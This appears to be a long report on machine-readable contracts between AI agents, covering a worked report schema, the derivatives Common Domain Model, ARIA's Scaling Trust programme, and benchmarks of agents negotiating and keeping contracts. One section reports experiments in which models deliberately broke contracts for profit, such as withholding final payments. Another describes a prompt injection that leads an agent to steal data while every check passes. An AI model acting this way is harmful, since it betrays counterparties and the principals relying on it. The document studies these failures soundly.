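Language models could also help write the test cases. Mih allows a model to propose cases, provided fixed rules determine the expected results. For the quarterly report, a model might suggest an upload that starts before midnight and ends after it. The companies would choose the verdict, and each would check that its own software returns it.

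## One agreement written out in full, and who would maintain such a schema

The JACS record of the quarterly report had two conflicting deadlines, an undefined "Q1" and no consequence for failure. The record below fixes those faults. It is an invented illustration, not a published format.

```
vocabulary   report-terms, version 1.2, for the whole agreement
signed       15 January 2026, by both companies
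debtor       the supplier, through its sales agent
creditor     the customer, through its purchasing agent
authority    supplier: director's authorisation 88 (hash)
             customer: manager's mandate 17 (hash)
commitment   if the customer opens its order data by 1 February
             and pays 4,000 US dollars into escrow by 1 March,
             the supplier delivers a report that meets the
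             success condition
delegation   allowed; the supplier remains the debtor
success      arrived  >= 2026-01-15T00:00:00Z
             arrived  <  2026-03-16T00:01:00Z
             format   =  PDF
             charts   >= 1
             share of Q1 orders included  >= 99%
             orders from other dates      =  0
             stated revenue = revenue in order data, within 0.5%
             analysis = sound
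definitions  arrived: the customer's server has stored the whole file
             Q1: 1 October to 31 December 2025, in UTC
             sound: the order data support the main conclusions
evidence     customer: server log; hash of order data by 1 February
             supplier: the PDF; a list of the orders it used
evaluator    a program for the first seven lines
             analyst A for the last, within 10 days
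             analyst B if A is silent or either side objects
verdict      fulfilled, breached or undecided
undecided    server down at the deadline: 24 hours once it is back
             neither analyst answers: the last line counts as met
             a term has no definition: both companies must sign one
remedy       400 US dollars per day or part-day late, up to 2,000
             no report that passes by 31 March: full refund
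data         only the supplier and the analysts see the order data,
             and they delete it 30 days after the verdict
conflict     fields govern what they define; prose governs the rest
```

Each field is there because two companies could otherwise argue about it:

| Field | Dispute it prevents |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Whether a term has its January meaning or a later one |
| Debtor and creditor | Whether the customer must pursue the supplier or the maker of its agent |
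| Authority | Whether a company can disown the deal because its agent had no power to sign |
| Commitment | Whether the supplier owes a report to a customer that hasn't paid |
| Delegation | Whether a subcontractor's failure excuses the supplier |
| Success and definitions | Whether noon on 15 March is late, and which months "Q1" covers |
| Evidence | Whether the report arrived, and whether the customer changed its order data afterwards |
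| Evaluator | Whose opinion of the analysis counts |
| Verdict and undecided | Whether missing evidence counts for or against the supplier |
| Remedy | What a late or inadequate report costs |
| Data | Who may see the customer's orders, and for how long |
| Conflict | Which text wins when prose and fields differ |

The last row reflects a choice to give the fields precedence over the covering letter. Suppose the letter still promises the report "by March 15", and the report arrives at 10 p.m. in New York on that day. That is 02:00 UTC on 16 March, so the report is on time by the letter but late by the fields, and the supplier pays.

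The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body for financial firms, has considered both answers. In ISDA's *Smart Derivatives Contracts* (2018), the formal text governs the terms that software performs, and ordinary language governs the rest. ISDA's *Legal Guidelines for Smart Derivatives Contracts* (2019) suggest either that the ordinary-language version should prevail if the two conflict, or that lawyers should validate the code. Letting the ordinary-language version prevail protects a company from a coding error, but it also gives whoever loses an automatic verdict a reason to dispute it.

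### Four cases

**Noon on the deadline day.** The upload finishes at noon UTC on 15 March, 12 hours and one minute before the cut-off. The program can confirm this at once from the server log. If the report passes the other lines, the verdict is "fulfilled".

If the file opens but holds wrong figures, the result depends on which figure is wrong. For example, if revenue is $2 million in the order data but $2.1 million in the PDF, the seventh line fails. The verdict is then "breached" unless the supplier uploads a corrected file before the deadline.

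If the revenue is right but a chart overstates returns for one product, the program doesn't test for that error. Analyst A has to decide whether it undermines the main conclusions, and analyst B might disagree. The companies get a verdict, but another pair of analysts might have given a different one. If the customer's database is wrong, a report that repeats the error passes, because the condition compares the report with the database and not with the actual sales.

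The timing also favours the customer. A supplier that delivers on 15 March might not learn until 25 March that its analysis is unsound. By then it owes the maximum $2,000 and has six days to produce a better report. A careful supplier would deliver early or negotiate a period for corrections.

Suppose the supplier subcontracts the analysis to a research firm, which finishes late, and the report arrives at 09:00 UTC on 18 March. The verdict is "breached", and the supplier owes $1,200 for two full days and part of a third day of delay. Whether the research firm must reimburse the supplier depends on their own contract, so this record contains no verdict on that.

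Suppose instead that the research firm was late because the customer's data connection failed for two weeks in February. The customer promised to open the data by 1 February, but the record doesn't require it to keep the data open, so the program would still return "breached". The standard agreement for derivatives separates events where one party is at fault from events where neither is, such as a natural disaster, but the report record does not.

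**A vocabulary revised mid-contract.** On 1 March, the maintainers of the vocabulary publish version 1.3, in which a file counts as "arrived" only after it passes a virus scan. The supplier's upload ends at 23:50 on 15 March, and the scan ends at 00:20 the next day. The report would be late under version 1.3, but it is on time because the record specifies version 1.2.

A revision that fills a gap is harder to handle. Suppose version 1.2 doesn't specify whether a cancelled order counts as an order, and version 1.3 excludes cancelled ones. The customer's database holds 20,000 orders for the quarter, 300 of them cancelled, and the supplier's list has the other 19,700. The list covers 98.5% of the orders if cancelled ones count and 100% if they don't. Version 1.3 shows what the maintainers now prefer, but neither company agreed to it. The verdict is "undecided" until both sign a definition. A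 company that would lose by signing may refuse, and the two would then need a court or an arbitrator.

### The Common Domain Model for derivatives

Someone has to write, correct and publish a vocabulary like "report-terms". The derivatives industry has done this on a large scale. A derivative is a contract whose payments depend on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. Firms have recorded the events over the course of a trade differently, so they have had to reconcile their records with each other's.

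The Common Domain Model (CDM) is a shared, machine-readable description of financial products and of what can happen to a trade. ISDA published a first draft in October 2017. Clack (2017), in *Design discussion on the ISDA Common Domain Model*, found "considerable complexity" in it. In June 2018, ISDA released the first digital version, which covered only simple interest-rate and credit derivatives (ISDA, 2018). The model now also covers securities, securities lending and commodities, according to FINOS, the open-source foundation that hosts it.

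The CDM treats every event as a change from one state of a trade to another. FINOS's *Event Model* defines nine basic operations:

- execution, which creates a trade
- changes of quantity, terms or party (three operations)
- exercise of an option
- contract formation, which attaches a legal agreement
- reset, which updates a value such as a floating interest rate
- transfer of cash or another asset
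- split, which copies a trade

Larger events combine these operations. In one example, a party transfers part of a trade to Bank Z. The software splits the trade into two copies and sets one to $5,000 and the other to $8,000. It then makes Bank Z a party to the $5,000 copy. Either all the steps take effect together or none does, so the records can't show Bank Z's new trade without also reducing the old one.

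Software also works out the event's name from its parts. A function classifies an event as a termination if the only operation is a change of quantity, with or without a transfer, the quantity falls to zero, the trade's final state is "terminated", and nobody has declared a different intent. Two banks that run this function on the same record get the same name. FINOS has written such functions for 23 events.

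A reduction in the size of a trade could be the correction of a typing error, a partial termination or the rebalancing of a portfolio. FINOS's *BusinessEvent*, the schema for these records, includes an "intent" field because the operations alone are sometimes ambiguous and somebody has to state what the change was for.

The framework in ISLA's *Common Domain Model* (2019), which uses securities lending as its example, also requires both sides to accept an event. One party proposes a step, and a business event is created only if the other accepts it. An A2A server, by comparison, can mark a task as completed without the client's agreement.

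### Why derivatives were a good candidate

Derivatives are unusually well suited to a shared model. The products are fairly standard, and firms can build many of them from the same parts. An interest rate swap, for example, combines two streams of payments. Firms also make the same kinds of trade repeatedly, so they can reuse each definition.

The industry also already had a common contract, the ISDA Master Agreement. Two firms sign it once, and it governs the trades they make under it. It contains eight standard events of default, rules on notices and a choice of law, so the CDM's designers didn't have to invent these. The contract-formation operation can attach the master agreement to a trade.

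Firms also have a financial reason to want identical meanings. A bank often offsets the risk of one swap with another. If the two contracts define a payment slightly differently, the bank keeps some of the risk it thought it had removed. The supplier of a quarterly report has no comparable reason to care whether other suppliers define "delivered" the same way.

ISDA still recommends automating only some terms. Its 2018 paper favours those that many firms use in the same form, that don't involve too many interdependent rules, that depend on easily observed outside events, and that apply to more than one product. A formula for an interest payment meets these tests. A requirement to act "in good faith and a commercially reasonable manner" doesn't, because a lawyer probably couldn't confirm that a set of logical steps had the same legal effect.

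### What the industry leaves to people

A missed payment illustrates how much remains outside the code. In an example from ISDA's 2019 guidelines, Bank B fails to pay Bank A on Monday, and the contract allows one local business day to put this right:

1. On Tuesday, Bank A sends a notice of the failure.
2. Wednesday is a public holiday where Bank B is based, so it doesn't count.
3. Thursday is the day of grace.
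4. On Friday, if Bank B still hasn't paid, an event of default occurs.

A program with the right holiday calendar could compute that date. But the default generally only gives Bank A the right to end the trades, and Bank A may not want to use it, for example because it might then have to pay Bank B a large sum. ISDA calls this discretion potentially valuable and advises developers to preserve it. In the report record, by contrast, the $400 charge applies automatically, which is reasonable for a small sum but would be a poor rule if the customer wanted to keep a good supplier.

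ISDA also expects negotiation, courts and occasionally arbitration to resolve most disputes, at least at first. It recommends letting either party pause automatic payments during a dispute, since no one could write every possible settlement into code in advance.

FINOS's *Common Domain Model* (2026), an overview of the model's use in smart contracts, acknowledges that the workflow part of the model is under-developed, so firms that use the same model may still combine its functions in slightly different ways. The proposed remedy is a free library of ready-made functions and workflows, starting with resets.

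### The cost of one-off agreements

A vocabulary that costs $200,000 to write and test would add 20 cents to each of a million trades, but $4,000 to each of 50 reports, which is as much as the report itself costs. A company that buys a report every quarter could reuse most of its record and change only the dates, but a company that commissions a single logo couldn't.

One-off work can still use general definitions for money, time and file delivery, because these are the same whether the file contains a report or a logo. The parties would have an evaluator judge the quality of the work. This takes less effort than defining "sound analysis" for every industry, but each disagreement takes more effort to settle.

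Language models may reduce the work of turning existing contracts into structured records. ISDA (2025) tested how well eight models could extract five clauses from agreements about collateral, the assets that firms pledge against what they owe, and express them in the CDM. Several were more than 90% accurate when they received information specific to these agreements, and some made no errors on the simpler clauses. Someone would still have to check the output, because a model that got each clause right 90% of the time would get all five right only 59% of the time if its errors were independent.

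These models also had the CDM as a target. Without an agreed model, each company would first have to decide what the fields meant.

### ISO's language for obligations

An agreement about unusual work can also borrow general terms for who owes what. The international standard ISO/IEC 15414 defines an "enterprise language" for describing organisations and their computer systems. Milosevic and Rabhi (2026), in *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns*, apply it to groups of AI agents and people. The language has three kinds of token:

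| Token | Meaning | In the report example |
|---|---|---|
| Burden | The holder must do something | The supplier must deliver the report |
| Permit | The holder may do something | The supplier may read the order data |
| Embargo | The holder must not do something | The supplier must not share the order data |

An agent can pass a burden to another agent, and the record keeps the whole chain of transfers. Legal responsibility stays with the people or organisations the agents act for, which the standard calls parties. Milosevic and Rabhi add that an agent can't transfer its intent the way it transfers a burden. A research firm that takes on the analysis becomes obliged to do it without acquiring the supplier's reasons for wanting it done well.

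Writing the report record in these terms exposes a mistake. The record lets the supplier delegate the analysis to a research firm, but only the supplier and the two analysts may see the order data, so the burden can pass to a firm that isn't allowed to see the data it needs. In the third case, the supplier may have breached the data clause before the report was late. Adding a fourth kind of access, for approved subcontractors, would solve this.

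Milosevic and Rabhi's main example is a system that matches patients to clinical trials. A physician holds the burden of deciding on enrolment, and an embargo stops any AI agent from making the final decision. Software can check that each permit to read patient data has a matching consent, but this check relies on the consent record being accurate. They also describe early industrial use of the tokens by XMPRO, a software company.

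The standard's tokens specify who must deliver but don't define "deliver", so the companies would still need a vocabulary for their own trade.

### Scaling Trust

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, is trying to make custom agreements cheap enough for ordinary use. Its £49.8 million Scaling Trust programme funds tools that let agents deal securely with strangers. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) divides the work into four parts:

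1. Requirement gathering turns a user's vague wishes into a security policy.
2. Negotiation combines the policies of several users into one that they share.
3. A "security reasoner" turns the shared policy into a protocol the agents can run.
4. Reporting turns the record of what happened into a short statement that the user can verify.

ARIA uses "contract" broadly, to include security protocols. In one of its examples, a delivery van's agent pays residents' agents a few pence for the pollution the van causes in their street, an agreement too small to be worth paying a lawyer to draft.

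ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) offers grants of £100,000 to £3 million for projects of up to 18 months. The negotiation part includes "contracting languages" for verification, dispute resolution and logging. ARIA expects the component grants to go mostly to negotiation and the security reasoner. Turning a person's words into requirements may therefore receive less attention, although the error over "Q1" first arises at that step.

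A separate contest, the Arena, will have an initial prize pool of £8 million. Agents will earn points for completing tasks and for following their security policies, while "red team" agents try to make them break those policies. This should be a good test of a promise not to leak the customer's order data. It will be less informative about "sound analysis" if the organisers supply the definition of success for each task, because the agents then won't have to agree on one. Applications closed in March 2026, so most of the funded work is probably still under way.

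### New versions and old contracts

A vocabulary has to change as its users find mistakes, but contracts written in an earlier version may depend on those mistakes. According to ISDA's *Milestone Update for the Common Domain Model* (2023), version 5.0 of the CDM appeared in November 2023. FINOS has since published documentation for version 7.0.0, and the pages for versions 5 and 6 are still available.

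Keeping old software working can weaken the checks on new records. The CDM used to describe operations differently, and some firms still use the old method. FINOS therefore allows an event record with no instructions in the current format, although it intends to require at least one once the old method is gone. Until then, the schema can't reject a new record for lacking them.

Moving every contract to the latest version at once would avoid this, but would require reopening agreements that both sides had already signed. If only some contracts moved, two that a bank meant to offset each other could end up with different terms. For a single report, keeping the original version is simpler, provided both companies save a copy. A web address isn't enough, because the maintainers might change or remove the page.

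### Privacy

Contracts can stay private even when the vocabulary they use is public, just as anyone can download the CDM without seeing a bank's trades. An individual record reveals more than the vocabulary does, and each field added to help an evaluator also gives more information to anyone else who can read the record.

The customer's mandate, for example, allows the agent to spend up to $5,000, and a supplier that saw the limit during negotiations would have little reason to accept $4,000. The record therefore contains only a hash of the mandate. A supplier that guessed the mandate's wording could still find the limit by computing the hash for every whole-dollar amount up to $10,000 and seeing which one matched. Adding a long random number to the mandate before hashing it would prevent this. The supplier would then need some other assurance that the price was within the limit, such as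 a proof of the kind Gabbay outlines, which can keep the limit private.

The promise to delete the order data is harder to check. ARIA notes that someone who shares sensitive data today has to trust the recipient to delete it. It hopes agents will eventually be able to prove deletion with cryptography, but the customer in this example would have to trust the analysts.

### Who writes the definitions

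Definitions can benefit one side financially at the other's expense. The supplier gains time if "arrived" means the start of an upload, and the customer gains time if it means the end of a virus scan. A large customer could publish a vocabulary that favoured buyers on a dozen such points and require every supplier to use it. Each choice might look like a technical detail, and a supplier with one small order would have little reason to pay someone to read them all.

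The CDM's owners took some precautions against this kind of control. ISDA and two other trade associations moved the model to FINOS in February 2023, and ICMA's *FINOS Launches Common Domain Model Project* (2023) gives neutrality as one of the reasons. Working groups develop the model in the open, with named editors and maintainers. FINOS's *Governance* requires proposals to follow the model's design principles.

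The associations kept some influence, however. When ISDA (2022) announced the choice of host, it said one requirement was that the associations could oversee the governance of contributions. This is understandable, since their members know the contracts and bear the cost of errors. But firms that can afford to send experts to working groups are likely to have more say than those that can't. An open licence lets a dissatisfied firm make its own version, but this isn't much use if its trading partners keep using the original.

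ARIA worries that agents will deal with each other through a few large platforms that control identity, rules and fees. It wants agents to negotiate directly instead. That would remove the platforms' advantage, but the stronger party in a negotiation would still have one. For example, a large customer's agent could propose its own definition of "arrived" and refuse to deal with any supplier that wanted a different one.

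## How well AI agents write and keep formal and plain-language contracts

Even a good shared vocabulary is of little use to agents that can't work with it. For an agreement like the one on the quarterly report, an agent needs three abilities:

- writing a contract that means what the parties intended
- interpreting it in the same way as the other party
- keeping it, even when breaking it would pay

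An agent may have some of these and lack others. The supplier's agent might define "Q1" perfectly and then send the report late because another customer pays more. Most experiments test only one or two of the abilities:

| Experiment | Ability it tests | What happens to an agent that breaks the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Translating prose into formal specifications | Writing | Does not arise |
| Negotiating a catering contract | Writing | Does not arise |
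| Carrying out a catering contract | Keeping | The other party may stop cooperating |
| Using links and tokens that expire | Keeping | The online service rejects the request |
| Trading in a board game | Writing and keeping | Nothing, unless a contract lets software make the transfer |

None of these studies compares how two parties interpret the same text. In the catering and board-game experiments, a separate model interprets the contract for both sides.

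### Translating prose into formal terms

*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) set 25 open-weight models a demanding writing task in TLA+, a formal language for describing how a computer system may behave. Each model wrote 26 specifications from plain-language descriptions with each of four prompting methods, for 650 attempts per method in all.

The method that did best on syntax produced valid TLA+ in only 26.6% of attempts. Specifications with valid syntax then went to a model checker, a program that explores the states a specification allows and looks for errors. Only one method produced any that passed, in 56 of 650 attempts (8.6%). The other three methods scored zero because of missing modules and directory conflicts, so their scores don't show that all of their specifications were wrong.

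Results varied widely between the models in these averages. With one method, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote valid syntax for 92.3% of the specifications. The best model at the model-checking stage passed 53.8%.

A specification can also pass both checks but mean the wrong thing. If a model wrote "or" instead of "and" between two lines of the report condition, the code would be valid, but a late report with charts could pass. *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a paper on translating mathematical statements into Lean, therefore scores meaning separately. A translation counts only if the code compiles and two judging models each give its meaning at least 9 out of 10.

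*Beyond Postconditions* (2025) uses test programs instead of judges to evaluate specifications. The researchers generate many faulty versions of a correct program and check whether a specification written from the program's description can distinguish them from the correct one. The two companies' shared test cases check the report condition in a similar way.

### Negotiating a catering contract

Ordinary business terms can be much easier to translate. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents negotiated a catering contract in plain language, and a separate model converted each contract into prices, deliveries and payments. The researchers checked all 159 final contracts by hand and found no conversion errors. However, the agents had to state the core terms explicitly, which made the conversion easier.

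In the game, a supplier makes pizza, pasta and soup over five production weeks, and the customer can pay in six other weeks. The game has six versions, which differ in how much ingredient prices, spoilage and delivery losses depend on chance. Only the supplier knows the odds. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in every pairing.

Sajja and colleagues valued each contract by what the two sides could expect to gain if both kept it. When nothing depended on chance, the agents' contracts were fairly close to the best possible. In the two most uncertain versions, only three of the nine pairings in one and seven in the other reached contracts that, on average, benefited both sides. Across all versions, 15.1% of contracts left at least one side worse off than it would have been without a deal.

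A much simpler negotiating program did better. It starts with a high target and lowers it as the deadline approaches:

target(t) = w + (o − w) · (1 − (t/T)^(1/β))

Here w is what the program would have without a deal, o is its opening target, T is the last round, and β controls how quickly it concedes. If w is $20, o is $60 and β is 1, the target halfway through the negotiation is $40. The program accepts any offer that meets its current target. Otherwise, it randomly changes the other side's last offer until the result meets the target, then proposes the changed offer.

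The program found contracts that benefited both sides, even in a highly uncertain version of the game, without revealing its private information. But the comparison favors the program, because Sajja and colleagues plotted its best results over a range of settings and only the average of three runs for each pair of language models. They also gave the program formulas for estimating profit in this game.

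None of the agents' contracts had a contingency clause, although one could have helped when ingredients ran short. For example, if the tomatoes spoil, the supplier can't make pizza but can still make pasta, and the customer values two extra pastas as much as one extra pizza. When the prompt encouraged such clauses, the agents added them, but the contracts became hardly more complete or more likely to succeed, apparently because the agents struggled to find clauses that fit the risk.

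Agents do better when they negotiate little beyond quantity and payment. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), nine models reached agreement in 98.9% of simulated supply negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible gains. However, they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25.

### Breaking a contract when it pays

To test keeping separately from writing, Sajja and colleagues generated 180 catering contracts themselves and had the agents carry them out. The other party was a program, which in one set of games kept to the contract for as long as the agent did. There was no court or penalty. The results for agents in the supplier's role were:

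| Supplier | Average profit | Games with an unprovoked breach |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $54.70 | 28.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $53.90 | 41.7% |
| Program that keeps its contracts | $49.00 | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | $40.70 | 16.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 earned more than the program, but only by breaking contracts. In one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredient costs, then deliberately stopped. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract without provocation in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment after all the food had arrived.

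Difficulty doesn't explain the breaches, since agents broke contracts about as often when they had a 95% chance of being able to fulfil them as when they had a 55% chance. In a preliminary analysis of the agents' written reasoning, 93.6% of breaches by customers and 55.6% of those by suppliers appeared deliberate.

But the agents' only instruction was to maximise their own gain, and withholding the last payment is a good way to do that in a single deal without enforcement. The experiment therefore shows what these agents do when nobody asks them to honour a contract, not that they are unable to honour one.

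Breach rates fell sharply, to between 2.8% and 13.1%, when Sajja and colleagues forbade unprovoked breaches or told the agents to expect further dealings with the same partner. With both instructions, customers earned roughly as much as the program that keeps its contracts, and suppliers earned much less. The further dealings existed only in the prompt, so the result doesn't show how agents behave over a series of real contracts.

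A company can't see the other side's prompt, so relying on it would be unwise. In the report record, the customer pays into escrow before the report arrives, so it can't withhold the last payment.

### Copying a link exactly and using it in time

An agent can also break terms without meaning to. Suppose the customer's server gives the supplier's agent an upload link that is valid for 15 minutes. The agent has to use the link in time and copy it exactly, because a single changed character can make it useless. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRACTBENCH*, call an item with such conditions an "observation contract". If a tool issues item o at time t₀ with a lifetime of τ, an agent that submits copy o′ at time t′ satisfies the contract if

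t₀ ≤ t′ < t₀ + τ and H(o′) = H(o),

where H is a hash function.

Wang and colleagues tested 38 model variants on 33 tasks, three times each. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 77 of 99 attempts (77.8%). Newer versions weren't always better:

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.8% |

GPT-5.1's additional failures mostly involved the content of an item or request rather than its timing. Wang and colleagues believe later training weakened habits such as copying text exactly. On one task that required waiting between requests, GPT-4o scored 0.80 and GPT-5 scored zero, because more capable models retried too aggressively.

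Model size did not reliably predict success either. In the Qwen 3.5 family, the success rate rose from zero at 4 billion parameters to 56.6% at 9 billion, but a Llama model with 70 billion parameters succeeded only 7.1% of the time.

Some of the failures began in the test environment, which can shorten long links or re-encode their characters, as real software sometimes does. A scripted solution still passed every task, so all the tasks were possible.

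The researchers also gave GPT-5.1 a second attempt at 42 failed runs. It succeeded on eight with a hint that named the correct type of error, six with no hint and five with a misleading hint. They consider the hints useful, but a difference of two or three successes is too small to establish that. For missed deadlines, they suggest changes to the surrounding software, such as machine-readable expiry times and automatic delays between retries.

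The agents had nothing to gain by breaking these rules, so the failures reflect a lack of care or skill. The newer models in the catering experiment may do better, but the benchmark doesn't cover them.

### The same agreement in code and in plain language

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares forms of contract in a board game called CT-Bench. Two agents cross a four-by-four board, and each move onto a red or blue square uses up a chip of that colour. One agent starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones. An agent scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left if it reaches the far corner, and nothing otherwise. Each agent can promise to use its own chips for some of the other's moves, but can later break that promise.

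Before the game, the agents could negotiate one of three contracts:

- **Squares, in code.** The agents agree who pays for which squares. A model turns their conversation into a structured list, both agents confirm it, and software transfers the chips automatically.
- **Squares, in plain language.** The agents agree on the same matters, but the contract is the conversation itself. At each move, a judging model reads it and decides whether the contract covers the move. If so, software transfers the chip.
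- **Points, in code.** The agents agree how to share the 20 points for finishing, and software transfers the points at the end.

Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards, with instructions to be selfish. These are averages across all models and boards:

| Contract | Share of the maximum joint score | Games in which both agents finished |
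|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% |
| Squares, in code | 89% | 79% |
| Squares, in plain language | 75% | 57% |
| Points, in code | 78% | 62% |

Software enforced both kinds of contract about squares, so enforcement can't explain why the coded version did so much better. The judging model's mistakes probably can't either, because it wrongly approved only three of 1,155 moves, although that figure doesn't include moves it wrongly refused.

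The difference was especially large on boards where each agent needed the other's chips to finish. Both agents finished in 79% of these games with the coded contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with the plain-language one. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the agents needed four, so they had to arrange the rest during play. With plain-language contracts, they made only half as many of these arrangements as with coded ones. When they declined to trade, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time with plain-language contracts, against 74% with coded ones. They seem to have overestimated how much they had already agreed on.

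This suggests that code helped by making the agreement clearer. But the agents also had to review and confirm the coded list, and that step may account for some of the benefit. A plain-language summary that both agents had to confirm would have been a better comparison.

Enforcement mattered more when the partner was unreliable. In a further experiment on boards where each agent needed the other, GPT-4.1 moved first and played against two other models. Its average scores were:

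| Contract | Against Qwen-3-30B | Against Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 69.5 |
| Squares, in code | 54.0 | 60.0 |
| Squares, in plain language | 22.8 | 54.8 |
| Points, in code | 0.1 | 68.6 |

Without a contract, Qwen-3-30B broke all 31 of its promises to pay for GPT-4.1's moves, while Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all 41 of its own. Against Qwen-3-30B, even an enforced plain-language contract was much better than none. The points contract barely helped because it didn't bind either agent to pay for the other's moves. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 did best without any contract.

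Most results come from one run per board, although the ranking of the contracts held when GPT-4.1 played each board five times. The models are also older than those in the catering experiment.

### Contracts between unequal parties

On half of the 80 boards, the red agent could finish alone but the blue agent needed help. The coded contract about squares raised the blue agent's average score by 68% and did not significantly change the red agent's. In 49% of these contracts, both agents paid for the same number of squares, so the red agent often failed to use its stronger position.

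It was much more aggressive over points. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one agent stood to receive any points from the other. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, the red agent demanded all 20 of the blue agent's finishing points, settled for 18, and gave nothing in return.

When GPT-4.1 could see the other side's position and needs, the stronger agent negotiated terms with a net gain of 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when GPT-4.1 couldn't see them.

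On unequal boards, the two agents rarely both did better than they could have alone. Without a contract, no model achieved this on any of these boards. With one, models achieved it on only 6% to 10% of them, depending on the type of contract. Clear, enforced terms helped the weaker agent finish, but the stronger agent usually gained little from helping.

### Contracts that make cooperation pay

Some contracts give both sides a reason to cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested these contracts in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In its version, two agents each receive 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 3 and the other receives nothing. Each agent therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

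Now suppose a contract makes any agent that defects pay the other an amount p:

| | If the other agent cooperates | If the other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from cooperating | 2 | p |
| Payoff from defecting | 3 − p | 1 |

If both defect, the payments cancel out. Cooperation pays more in either case if p is greater than 1.

Six models played four games of this kind under different arrangements. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, reports the average results on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates:

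| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.072 |
| Partner's own recent record visible | 0.321 |
| Records of the partner and its past partners visible | 0.227 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.587 |
| A mediator that can act for the agents | 0.695 |
| A contract with automatic payments | 0.801 |

Tewolde suggests that contracts worked well because they made the changed incentives explicit, whereas an agent has to work out what a partner's record implies. But these contracts were both exact and automatically enforced, so the experiment can't separate the effect of exactness from that of enforcement. Tewolde also cautions that other versions of the same arrangements might rank differently.

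### Agents that write their own enforcement

In all of these games, the researchers supplied the enforcement system. In a project that ARIA funded to help shape Scaling Trust, Samuele Marro, Angelo Huang and Emanuele La Malfa investigated whether agents could design and enforce agreements themselves. Marro says they can in *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, an ARIA interview about the project. The agents negotiate an agreement, write it as a smart contract and put it on a blockchain. He hopes to extend the approach from two agents to up to a thousand, and from contracts to whole systems for working together.

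The interview gives no success rates, so it is hard to judge how reliably the agents do this. Marro says the resulting enforcement systems "cannot be undermined". That may be true of a correct contract on a secure blockchain, but a smart contract also enforces its author's mistakes. In *Light and shadows of smart contract development with LLMs*, Napoli, Romani and colleagues had language models turn legal contracts into smart contracts. The models were increasingly able to write valid code, but even the best did significantly worse on intricate contracts, and the researchers found serious vulnerabilities across all the generated contracts.

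## Whether accountability requires a shared schema: the argument and its objections

In some of these experiments, agents cooperated better when they had exact terms in common. A stronger claim is that nobody can hold agents from different companies to account without such terms. The argument for it has six premises:

1. Accountability for a breach needs a verdict that someone who trusts neither side can reach.
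2. A verdict depends on a record of what happened and a standard to judge it by.
3. Cryptography can authenticate the record. But if the same valid record meets standard F and fails standard G, nothing in the signatures chooses between F and G.
4. Signing the text of the standard helps only if the parties interpret that text alike.
5. The parties therefore need a common interpretation.
6. For software agents, the interpretation must be machine-readable, and the parties must agree on it before the agents act.

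If all six are true, the companies need a shared schema with fixed semantics. The first two mostly define accountability, and the third is a point of logic. Most of the disagreement is about the last two.

### The noon delivery under two standards

Suppose the quarterly report arrives at noon UTC on 15 March. The customer's server signs a timestamp, which the supplier accepts as accurate. As before, the delivery is on time under the words "by March 15" in the original JACS record (standard F) and 12 hours late under the record's deadline field (standard G).

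A program that verifies a signature takes the record, the signature and a public key, and returns "valid" or "invalid". It doesn't take F or G as an input, so it returns "valid" whichever standard the companies meant. More signatures or a longer hash chain would make the arrival time more certain but wouldn't help show which standard is the right one.

Signing the standard doesn't solve this on its own. Both companies had signed the JACS record, which contained both F and G. They could delete G and sign a definition of "by March 15", but they might interpret the definition differently too.

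The companies can stop this regress with a program. If both sign a line of code that tests whether the arrival time is earlier than midnight at the end of 15 March, and both agree to be bound by its output, the code gives the same verdict even if one company has misread it. They still need to agree on what counts as arrival, but they no longer need to interpret the deadline alike. Premise 5 is therefore too strong, because the companies need a common way to get from the record to a verdict, and a common interpretation is only one such way.

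### The AI Identity paper's version

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) make a similar argument in *AI Identity*, a review of about 80 sources on how to identify AI agents. They call it a "category error" to assume that cryptographic correctness implies semantic correctness.

In one example, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads, and the agent then steals data from a database. The agent runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can prove which code it is running. The proof is correct, since nobody changed the code. A second proof correctly shows that the agent had permission to use the database. Every check passes because none tests why the agent acted.

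Otsuka and colleagues, however, use "semantic" to refer to the agent's intent, not the meaning of a contract. An agent's intent doesn't determine whether it fulfils a contract. A supplier's agent with honest intentions could deliver at noon and still be late under G, and a hijacked agent could fulfil the promise by delivering the right report on the 14th. The example from Otsuka and colleagues supports the general point behind premise 3, that a valid proof can leave the important question open, but it doesn't show that companies need common definitions.

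Another passage in the paper comes closer to doing so. Each time one agent delegates to another, it should pass on narrower permissions than its own. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the services receiving these permissions have no shared vocabulary for comparing them, so software can't check whether they have been narrowed. For example, if the supplier's agent may "read reports" and lets a subcontractor's agent "view analytics", a program can't tell whether the second permission is narrower. A person might work it out by asking both companies, but not in the fraction of a second before a server has to allow or refuse a request.

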